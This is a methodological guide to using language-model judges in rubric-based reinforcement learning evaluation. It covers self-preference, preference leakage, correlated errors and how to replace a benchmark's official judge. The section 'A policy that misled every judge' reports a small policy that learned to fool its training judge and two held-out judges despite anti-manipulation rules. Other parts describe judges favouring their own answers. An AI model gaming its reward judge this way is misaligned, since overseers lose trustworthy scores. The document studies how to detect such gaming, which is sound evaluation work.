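Running a separate judge is usually affordable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three of the cheaper current models each graded about 5,000 criteria, one at a time, for $2 to $20 per model. At those prices, grading 500 answers from the untrained policy and 500 from the trained one, with ten criteria per answer, would cost $4 to $41.

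### Another model of the same family

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a larger GPT model should remove some careless grading errors. It is less likely to remove biases shared across the GPT family, since related models are trained on much of the same data. Many judges also favour answers generated by themselves or by related models, so it matters how closely the judge is related to the policy.

Yes-or-no criteria don't reliably prevent a judge from favoring its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models answer coding problems and instruction-following prompts, then grade one another's answers and their own, using only criteria that a program could also check. They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, and divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models'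 answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On the coding problems, the ratio was 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right, so its mistakes were rare, but it made them far more often in its own favour. On the instruction-following prompts, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

For HealthBench, which has no such program, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, although five of the twelve ratios were below 1. It affected criteria that deduct points more than those that add them, and criteria about communication or emergency referrals more than those about accuracy.

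Other evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked the two medical answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes the judge's own answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of family. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference in GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. Both judges scored Sonnet's answers higher on average, Luna by 0.012 and Sonnet by 0.003, on scores of about 0.87. The test covered only one model from each family.

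Much of this bias cancels in a before-and-after comparison. A Qwen judge that overrates Qwen models will overrate both the untrained and the trained policy. The bias doesn't cancel when an evaluator compares policies from different families, or when training makes the policy more like the judge.

### Preference leakage

A policy trained on another model's answers comes to resemble that model, and a judge related to that model may then favour the policy. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, a small base model, on each set of answers. The three models that had written the answers then judged these "students" in pairs on Arena-Hard and a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0.

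Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad A_j = \frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

The score is how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the two judges' average rating of that student, divided by that average. For example, if each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%. GPT-4o and Gemini had a score of 23.6%. If their preferences were equally strong, each judge would have given its own student about 62% of the wins.

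Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers.

| Relationship of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Its ancestor (the writer had itself trained on the judge's answers) | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same family and series (for example, GPT-4o wrote and GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
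| Same family, older series (for example, GPT-4o wrote and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged) | 2.8% |

All of these scores come from GPT and Gemini judges and Mistral students, and are reported without error margins. The judges in the last row are also weaker. A judge whose verdicts are closer to random shows less favouritism of any kind, so 2.8% may understate how much models in the same family share preferences.

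The score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1%, and it rose to 1.7% with a larger student, Qwen2.5-14B. A score near zero doesn't show that either judge is impartial, because it would also occur if GPT-4o and Llama scored each other's students as generously as their own. In that case, Llama would be a poor check on a policy that had learned from GPT-4o, even though the two models come from different companies.

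Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so Li and colleagues also used human-labelled comparisons. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the answer from a model trained on GPT output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate calibration set cut the difference to 7.3 points. Changing the judge's prompt to counter the bias didn't help.

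Style and formatting seem to transmit some of the bias. Given an answer, a small classifier identified which of the three students wrote it with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, one leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing didn't reduce GPT-4's errors on the human-labelled comparisons, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the judge's scores, not its text. The closest experiment in the study used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the larger models only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from those choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, which seems low but may not carry over to GRPO training, because the DPO students learned from a fixed set of choices, while a GRPO policy keeps receiving verdicts on its newest responses.

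Many policies have also learned from another model's text before reinforcement learning, so evaluators should ask which models wrote that text as well as which judge supplied the reward. Even a small share of that text may matter, because Li and colleagues found that leakage rose steadily with the proportion of synthetic data, with no safe threshold.

### A judge from another family

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. The judges chose between pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which response is better. The average correlation of errors was 0.40 between two Gemini models, 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, and 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model. In this test, the correlation was much lower when the judges differed in capability,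 but no lower when they only came from different companies.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91–93% of pairs, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap may come from a few wrong or debatable labels. Good judges would all be marked wrong on those pairs, which would make up a larger share of a good judge's apparent errors than of a weaker judge's. The responses also did not come from a policy trained against a judge.

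Frontier and small models' errors have a low correlation, which is reassuring in the common case where a frontier judge checks a policy trained with a small one. The choice is harder when the training judge is a frontier model. Small open judges make different mistakes, but they chose correctly on only about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges together, without the small judges, reached 93.3%.

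A judge of a different design may still share the training judge's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. In the cases where one of them, Jev, was most confidently wrong, ordinary language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors mostly repeated the errors too. However, the human raters and the judges had different instructions, so some of these apparent errors may only be differences in grading conventions.

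A judge that shares a model's errors can inflate that model's score. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges that treated their own answers as correct accepted wrong answers that matched theirs, and so overrated models weaker than themselves. A rubric that includes the correct fact leaves less room for this than one that only requires the answer to be "accurate".

### The same answers under two judges

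In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical prompts and rubrics with several training judges. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade the resulting policies on the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench. Because GPT-4o-mini had also been a training judge, they regraded the saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, which had not been a training judge, using the same criteria and grading prompt.

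Two of the policies each had two training judges. RaRE, the method Liu, Harrington and colleagues propose, gives more weight to the more confident judge and ignores responses on which the two disagree strongly. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair used an unweighted average with the same filter.

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini (rank) | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash (rank) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
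| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini (RaRE) | 36.35 (1) | 35.45 (1) | −0.90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 (2) | 32.18 (3) | −2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 (3) | 30.80 (4) | −3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 (4) | 33.15 (2) | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 (5) | 28.47 (6) | −5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 (6) | 29.00 (5) | −1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 29.64 (7) | 28.45 (7) | −1.19 |

GLM scores all seven policies lower, but not by the same amount. The two policies trained with a single GPT judge lost 4.1 points on average, while the three trained with a single judge from another family lost 1.3.

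RaRE stays first under GLM's scores, and only three of the 21 pairs of policies change order. DeepSeek's policy overtakes both GPT-4o-mini's and the one trained with Gemini and DeepSeek together. Qwen's policy also overtakes GPT-4o's, but its half-point lead is too small to interpret, since the margin of error on each HealthBench score from GPT-4o-mini is about one point. Liu, Harrington and colleagues reasonably describe the rankings as similar, but a developer choosing a single judge to train with would get a different answer from each. By GPT-4o-mini's scores, the GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and GPT-4o policies are practically tied, within 0.35 points. By GLM's scores, DeepSeek's policy leads GPT-4o's by 4.7 points.

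The most obvious explanation is that GPT-4o-mini overrates policies that have learned to score well with GPT judges. That doesn't fully explain why the policy trained with GPT-4o lost more than the one trained with GPT-4o-mini, or why RaRE lost less than a point although GPT-4o-mini had supplied one of its two ratings. GLM might also share some of DeepSeek's biases and overrate DeepSeek's policy. Expert grades on a sample of the same answers could separate these explanations. The regrading also covered only trained policies, so it doesn't show how much of each policy's gain over the untrained model would remain under the new judge.

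The training logs from related runs contain examples of lenient judging. In one, the rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the response concluded that overriding it could be justified. A DeepSeek judge rated the response 1.96 out of 5, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99. When these two judges disagreed strongly, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of cases.

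Regrading a policy's saved answers requires no new training or responses, so it takes less compute than most other checks.

### Another rubric, or none

A second rubric helps only if its gaps differ from those of the first. The two often share gaps because most criteria reward including something, both in typical training rubrics and in the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. A second rubric written by the same model as the first is especially likely to leave out the same things.

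Without a rubric, a judge can penalise faults that nobody thought to list. This is how Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders preferred the untrained model. But the judge's own preferences also have more influence. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, seven of eight judges still favoured their own answers when they ranked answers on overall quality with no criteria. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they rated one answer at a time. A rubric-free test is therefore safer when a judge unrelated to the policy rates each answer separately.

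*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* used two rubric-free judges that gave ratings of this form. The policy was a small model that rewrites a user's question as a search query. One version trained on a reward for finding passages that contain the answer. Other versions also received a score from a rubric based on experts' judgements of about 100 rewritten queries. A separate, fixed model then answered each question from the passages, and the two judges rated its answers.

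Adding the rubric to the reward raised the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.743 to 0.755 when the fixed model read three passages, and from 0.753 to 0.762 when it read ten. These gains are small but believable. By a program's count, the top three passages contained the answer 74.0% of the time, up from 71.9%. If finding the answer adds about 0.6 to a rating, which is plausible when the alternative is often "I don't know", two extra percentage points would raise the average by about 0.012, almost exactly the gain in the judges' ratings with three passages.

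The two judges' ratings also differed by a steady amount, about 0.12 on the study's measure, but this is weak evidence that they err independently. One judge's average rating was about 0.21 higher than the other's, and that constant difference accounts for about 0.11 of the 0.12.

### A policy that misled every judge

The hardest case for held-out judges is a policy trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues, which learned to mislead its training judge and also misled both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Although the policy was a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, its win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts was 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

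The training judge had learned from the reference judge's scores and written reasoning, so the two were not independent. To test whether the reasoning mattered, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained other judges on the scores alone. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the reference judge almost as well as before (85.1 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But policies trained with the scores-only judges learned to score highly with those judges and not with the reference judge. So two judges' agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence about whether one policy can fool them both, and it matters a great deal whether one judge learned from the other.

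GPT-4.1 was a more independent check that used different prompts and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have detected the problem.

The reference judge missed the pattern even though its prompt contained rules against manipulation, and it still missed the pattern after Liu, Yu and colleagues added rules specifically against it.

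The scores did contain some warning signs. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps, then rose sharply. The policy also won only 39.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, far below its result in creative writing. But a similar policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets, so a large gap between them isn't a dependable sign. The best clue was probably that such a small model appeared to rival o3.

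A different judge is therefore not enough, and someone has to read the outputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 and found the same strategy throughout, so even a handful would have exposed it. Rarer tricks take more reading. If a trick appears in a share $p$ of answers, someone who reads $n$ answers at random will miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

Reading 30 answers gives a 96% chance of seeing a trick that occurs in 10% of answers. For a trick that occurs in 3%, reading about 100 gives a 95% chance. Reading some of the highest-scoring answers exactly as the judge received them is also worthwhile, because successful tricks are most likely to be there.

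### Outcomes that a program can check

A second benchmark with a language-model judge adds less evidence than it seems to. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out why some benchmarks rank models alike. Under a test they borrowed from the social sciences, two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank models more similarly than two that share only a method.

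Desai and colleagues tried to predict how closely the rankings from two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal would agree, based on whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether both or neither used a language-model judge. The coefficient was 0.526 for the type of scoring and −0.058, close to zero, for the concept. When they separated the scoring into three types (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with a language-model judge), the coefficients were 0.275 for scoring and 0.138 for concept.

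The study compares scoring methods but doesn't isolate the effect of using the same judge model. Judged benchmarks may also resemble one another because they all require free responses. The format probably doesn't fully explain the resemblance, since free-response benchmarks scored by exact matching didn't separate cleanly from multiple-choice ones. If a policy improves on HealthBench and another judged benchmark, the two gains may partly reflect the same effect.

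Persuasive wording can't raise a score that a program computes by running the code or comparing the answer with a key. Liu, Harrington and colleagues used the GPQA Diamond answer key to score policies trained on science rubrics, testing each policy with ten orderings of the answer choices. The untrained model averaged 37.0%, RaRE 39.3%, and the policies with a single training judge between 36.1% and 38.4%. RaRE's lead over the other trained policies was within the margin of error.

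In medicine, by contrast, RaRE raised the HealthBench score from 25.7 to 36.4. The much smaller gain on GPQA doesn't show that the medical gain was false, because the subjects differ and a multiple-choice test mostly measures knowledge, which a short period of rubric training is unlikely to add. Tests scored by a program usually cover a narrow part of what an open-ended answer should do, so a flat result is hard to interpret, though a clear gain is strong evidence.

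Even a simple length limit can help test a policy's gains. Liu, Harrington and colleagues graded some policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts with answers cut off at about 4,000 characters. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b hit the limit on 97% of its answers and scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6. On the full English set, with a limit eight times as high, it scored 32.2 and the untrained model 25.7. Some of the drop must come from answers that lost their endings, but the policy's advantage clearly depended on room for very long answers.

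### Human experts

Human experts are the best check on errors that all language models share, but they are too slow to grade everything. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, grading 100 answers from the untrained policy and 100 from the trained one takes about 17 hours. Those grades are enough to estimate how far off the held-out judge is, and the judge can then grade the rest.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends making this estimate separately for every combination of judge and model. For RL training, that means checking the judge on both the untrained and the trained policy. Suppose the held-out judge marks 50% of criteria as met for the untrained policy and 62% for the trained one. Experts regrade a random sample from each and find that the judge overscored the untrained policy by 4 points and the trained one by 11. The corrected scores are 46% and 51%, a gain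 of 5 points instead of 12. If the experts had checked only the untrained policy, the evaluator would have subtracted 4 points from both scores and still reported a gain of 12.

Experts also disagree with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a single rater's mark on a language learner's essay matched the rounded average of the other raters' marks only 51.4% of the time. At least two experts should therefore grade some of the same answers, without knowing which policy wrote them.

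High agreement with human labels also doesn't guarantee that a judge assessed the content. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's test sets contained answers to everyday questions, some by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time, and no judge did significantly better.

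## Replace a benchmark's official judge without spoiling the comparison

Many rubric-based benchmarks specify an official judge, and their published scores come from it. Researchers still substitute other models, often to save money, since grading can be the largest cost of an evaluation. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) spent $1,136 on model use, $723 of it on grading. Others want a judge they can run themselves. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested open models as HealthBench judges because GPT-4.1 is closed, which makes results harder to reproduce. Sometimes researchers have to use a substitute because the company that runs the official judge has withdrawn it.

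Replacing a benchmark's official judge makes new scores incomparable with published ones, and the benchmark's evidence that its judge agrees with people no longer applies. HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1 with physicians, and according to Farrow and colleagues they also tuned the benchmark and its prompts to GPT-4.1. Neither the comparison nor the tuning shows how well another model would grade. Regrading all the systems with the new judge makes their scores comparable again, but checking whether that judge agrees with people requires a new comparison with human grades.

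### One run, two scores

AgentIF-OneDay is a benchmark of 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a slide deck, with 767 yes-or-no scoring points. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) used it to test a harness, the software that plans a language model's work, runs its tools and checks the result. In March 2026 they ran the harness on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the official judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored the run at 80.39%. By June they no longer had access to that judge. They regraded the same run with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the score fell to 77.27%.

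A 3.12-point difference can change a ranking. The best published rival, AutoClaw, scored 79.9% with the official judge. The March run is half a point ahead of AutoClaw if the official judge grades both, but 2.6 points behind if the successor grades the March run and AutoClaw keeps its official score.

A more accurate judge spoils the comparison as much as a less accurate one if it grades only one side. The successor may well be more accurate than the old judge. It checked that files existed, while the old judge relied on the agent's description of them. It rejected "IEEE Fellow" as a person's title because the criterion called for the full formal title. In a few cases it gave credit for partial successes that the old judge had missed.

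Zheng and colleagues' best result, with GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, is 82.1% under the successor judge. They rank it above AutoClaw's 79.9% under the official judge and argue that their lead is conservative because the successor is stricter. This is plausible, but they measured the strictness on a single run with a different underlying model, and the judge in that test was grading its own output. In the final experiments, the harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 74.3% under the successor, three points below the March run. Rerunning the harness, which may have changed since March, therefore shifted the score about as much as changing the judge did.

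Other comparisons in the study don't have this problem. The successor judge also graded a simpler version of the harness, without planning or final checks, which scored 77.1%. The 5-point gain over that version doesn't depend on the old judge.

### Why a weaker judge often gives a higher score

Ye and colleagues had three judges grade Qwen3-32B on HealthBench Hard. They also measured how well each judge agreed with the benchmark's physician verdicts.

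| Judge | Agreement with physicians (macro-F1) | Score given to Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (official) | 0.709 | 0.147 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 | 0.288 |

Qwen3-32B may have favoured its own answers, but Kimi comes from a different company and still scores them 70% higher than GPT-4.1 does. Yet by the usual measure of agreement with physicians, Kimi looks like an almost perfect replacement for GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B trails the published score of OpenAI's o3 on this test (0.32) by 17 points when GPT-4.1 grades it, but by only 3 when it grades itself.

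Ye and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the weaker judges' errors. A little algebra shows why errors would tend to push scores up on a hard test. Suppose that all criteria have equal weight and none carries a penalty. Let $s$ be the share of criteria that the official judge accepts, $a$ the share of its rejections that the substitute turns into acceptances, and $r$ the share of its acceptances that the substitute turns into rejections. The substitute's score is then

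$$s' = s(1-r) + (1-s)\,a$$

On a hard test the official judge rejects most criteria, so the substitute has more chances to wrongly accept a criterion than to wrongly reject one. With $a$ at 20% and $r$ at 5%, a system that the official judge scores at 20% gets 35% from the substitute, while a system at 70% gets 72.5%. The weaker system gains 15 points and the stronger one gains 2.5, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't convert one judge's scores into the other's.

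### How a substitute hides a gain or creates one

The same formula shows what happens when an evaluator uses the baseline's published score and grades only the new policy with the substitute judge. In the first hypothetical case, the new policy is 6 points better according to the official judge, and the substitute is stricter, rejecting 10% of the criteria that the official judge accepts. In the second, the new policy is no better than the baseline, and the substitute is laxer, accepting 20% of the criteria that the official judge rejects.

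| | Baseline | New policy | Apparent gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Stricter substitute, real gain** | | | |
| Official judge grades both | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Substitute grades only the new policy | 50 | 50.4 | +0.4 |
| Substitute grades both | 45 | 50.4 | +5.4 |
| **Laxer substitute, no gain** | | | |
| Official judge grades both | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Substitute grades only the new policy | 50 | 60 | +10 |
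| Substitute grades both | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the mixed comparison, the stricter substitute hides nearly all of a real improvement, and the laxer one shows a 10-point improvement where there is none. Regrading the baseline with the same substitute corrects both errors. The resulting gain of 5.4 is slightly too small because the substitute multiplies every difference by $1-a-r$, which is 0.9 here.

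Regrading works this well only if $a$ and $r$ are about the same for both systems. They probably won't be if the substitute was also the training judge, because training against a judge tends to raise $a$. It is easy to make the mistake of using one judge for both training and regrading, because a cheap judge is attractive for both.

### When the shift depends on the system

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case of unequal shifts. The benchmark tests whether an assistant acts on needs that a user implies but doesn't state. At certain turns of a scripted conversation, the official judge, GPT-5.4, marks the response as a pass, partial pass or fail against a prewritten rubric. Two other judges regraded the same responses from seven models in 50 of the 198 conversations.

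| Model | GPT-5.4 (official) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | **69.2** | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | **64.6** | **64.6** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| Average | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.4 |

The three judges are almost equally strict on average, but the averages hide large differences in how they score individual models. Switching from the GPT-5.4 judge to the Kimi judge lowers GPT-5.5's score by 9.4 points and raises Kimi K2.6's by 8.4. Favouritism towards related models probably explains part of this, since Claude also gets its highest score from the Claude judge.

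GPT-5.5 ranks first with the official judge, GPT-5.4, while Qwen3.5-397B ranks first with Claude and Kimi. This change could be chance, because each score has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points and Qwen's lead with Claude is only 0.9. The results are more informative for turns where the user has said the task is finished but the assistant can still offer something useful, such as a packing list for equipment the user mentioned earlier. GPT-5.5 scores highest on these turns with all three judges, but its lead over the runner-up falls from 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 to 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi.

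Harfi and colleagues also asked people to grade 60 of the responses. For the 45 that received at least three ratings, the majority mark matched GPT-5.4's on 29 and differed by more than one step on only three. They did not repeat this check for Claude or Kimi, so we can't tell from the human ratings which of the three columns is most accurate.

A substitute judge can also change which faults a benchmark detects. Farrow and colleagues took o3's answers to HealthBench questions, had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each, and checked whether the rubric score fell. Three judges graded the same 2,039 pairs.

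| Judge | Erroneous copy scored lower | Same score | Erroneous copy scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (official) | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% |

Gemini noticed more of the errors than the official judge, GPT-4.1, without preferring the erroneous copy more often. GLM noticed about as many as Gemini but preferred the erroneous copy twice as often. GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached the same outcome on only 56.7% of pairs. Random variation doesn't explain this, because GPT-4.1 repeated its outcome on 86.9% of pairs when it regraded a similar set on another day. The judges differed most over answers with an unsupported extra diagnosis. GPT-4.1 did barely better than chance on these and Gemini did much better, although there were only 41 such pairs. A policy that had learned to add speculative diagnoses would probably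 lose more points with Gemini than with GPT-4.1.

However, the rubrics were a bigger problem than the judge. Each of the three judges marked down the erroneous copy in fewer than half of the pairs, mostly because no criterion covered the fact that had changed.

### When the choice of judge matters less

The best evidence that judges can be interchangeable comes from *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three judges from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) graded 16 models in three ways.

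| Grading method | Models with the same rank, least similar pair of judges | Average gap between neighbouring models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 7 of 16 | 2.24 points |
| Yes-or-no criteria, unfiltered | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points |
| Yes-or-no criteria, filtered | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points |

Splitting the judgement into yes-or-no criteria removed most of the disagreement over ranks. Filtering the criteria removed the rest, but that step is partly circular, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose which criteria to drop using the same judges' verdicts on the same 16 models. One filter dropped any criterion that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, which almost by design makes a consistent ranking more likely. The unfiltered result, 14 of 16, is therefore the fairer estimate for a new set of models. The researchers haven't yet compared the verdicts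 with human ones, so people might still dispute a ranking that all three judges agree on.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that benchmark designers can change judges "without re-baselining". The rankings matched because each judge had graded all 16 models. Neighbouring models are only 3.26 points apart on average, so a judge that is 4 points more lenient would typically move a new model up a place if it graded only that model. Regrading was also cheap, since Gemini 3 Flash graded all 16 models for about $34, or $2.10 each, compared with about $7 each for GPT-4.1.

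Prosa and ProactBench reach different results because they differ in the breadth of their criteria, the spread of their scores and how often their judges agree. After filtering, Prosa has 8,408 criteria, each covering one narrow point, and the models' scores range from 43.3 to 88.6. All three judges gave the same verdict 83.8% of the time. In the ProactBench test, each model's score is based on about 160 verdicts on a broader principle, and the scores are within about 20 points of one another. The new judges agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 60–65% of verdicts. Changing the judge is much less likely to reorder systems whose scores are far apart, so it matters most for the small improvements that training runs often produce.

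The choice of judge also matters less when the criteria are specific. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed on 87.6% of verdicts for criteria written for a single question and 70.7% for criteria shared across many questions. In another experiment, Farrow and colleagues had three judges of very different ability score 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. They measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half.

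| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same 12 general criteria for every question | 58.3% | 64.9% | 79.4% |
| General criteria written for each question | 62.6% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| Criteria that name the expected facts | 78.5% | 81.7% | 82.6% |

With the fixed general rubric, the result depends heavily on what the judge already knows. When the criteria name the facts, the weakest judge does almost as well as the strongest. But similar results from different judges aren't necessarily a good sign. In the middle row, the gap is small mainly because GPT-4.1 does worse than it did with the fixed rubric.

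An answer key narrows the judge's task further, to deciding whether two answers match, but replacing the judge can still change scores a lot if the matching rule changes too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, most of whose questions have definite answers. On one of them, the same outputs from one model scored 0.3% when they had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. On questions about who carried out an attack, scores differed by up to 70 points depending on whether related groups and aliases, such as Fancy Bear for APT28, received credit. A new judge with unclear instructions may grade such answers differently from the old one, even when both have the same knowledge of the subject.

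### Making the substitution

The first step, before changing the judge, is to save everything the new judge will need. For an agent, this includes the files it produced as well as its final message. Zheng and colleagues' new judge, for example, opened spreadsheets and looked at screenshots. Berriche and colleagues distinguish between rescoring stored outputs and generating new ones. Only rescoring isolates the effect of the judge, since new outputs would differ from the old ones even if the judge stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues could measure the effect of losing their official judge only because they had kept the March run and its original score.

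The evaluator should then regrade every system in the comparison, including the untrained policy and any baseline from another group. If the other group hasn't released its system's responses, the evaluator can rerun the system, although the new result may differ from the published one for reasons unrelated to the judge. If a rerun isn't possible either, the evaluator can't report a valid direct comparison.

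While the official judge still runs, both judges should grade a sample of responses from each system to estimate $a$ and $r$ for that system. If the rates are similar across systems, dividing the difference between the substitute's scores by $1-a-r$ puts it on the official scale. In the first case of the worked example, 5.4 divided by 0.9 recovers the official gain of 6. If the rates differ, reading the disagreements may reveal favouritism, a trick learned in training or a misread criterion. When a company announces that it will retire a judge, evaluators should grade a varied set of responses with that judge while they can and store the verdicts. Any later substitute can then grade the same set.

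The substitute judge also needs its own check against human grades. HealthBench's physician verdicts are public, which makes this easy, and Ye and colleagues used them to test several open models. Macro-F1 alone isn't enough, since Kimi nearly matched GPT-4.1 on it but gave Qwen3-32B a much higher score than GPT-4.1 did. Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately would show which way scores are likely to move. As with any held-out judge, the check should include responses from the trained policy.

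Identifying a judge requires its version and settings as well as its name. HealthBench's code specifies the version of GPT-4.1 released on 14 April 2025, and its successor, HealthBench Professional, officially uses GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to low. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B-A22B's agreement with physicians fell by 0.055 when it graded without reasoning first, which is more than the difference between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. Berriche and colleagues recommend fixing the judge's model, prompt and sampling settings, and recording the date of the run for closed models.

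They also recommend reporting how many responses were unreadable and how these were counted. On one task, a model gave only 2 readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. The benchmark's rule ignored the other 998 and scored the model 100%, while counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%. A substitute judge can cause the same problem if it often fails to return a clear verdict. The evaluator should decide in advance whether to retry those cases or count them as unmet.

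The main table of the final report should contain scores from a single judge, plus a second column for the official judge's scores if it graded the same responses. Results quoted from publications belong in a separate table that names their judge. Zheng and colleagues mark quoted results with a symbol explained in the caption, but they list and rank them with their own results in one table. A reader who misses the symbol will mistake the 2.2-point lead over AutoClaw for a measured difference.

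Ye and colleagues used open judges for most evaluations during development, after checking that these showed the same trends as GPT-4.1, and then had GPT-4.1 grade the final models. The judge during training was Qwen3-32B or the policy itself, so GPT-4.1 was also a held-out judge for the models trained only on those rewards. GPT-4.1 gave Qwen3-32B a score of 0.147 on HealthBench Hard before the model was trained on the easier HealthBench questions, and 0.500 afterward.

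If the official judge supplied the training reward, its scores are still comparable with published ones but aren't held out. The evaluator therefore also needs a judge that had no part in training, and should use both judges to grade the policy before and after training.

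## Decide how many tasks, judges and training runs the claim needs

Even if a held-out judge grades both policies under identical conditions, the trained one may score higher by luck. That luck can come from the tasks the evaluator used, the responses sampled from the policy, the judge that graded them and the training run that produced the policy.

| Source of chance | Do more tasks reduce it? | What else reduces it |
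| --- | --- | --- |
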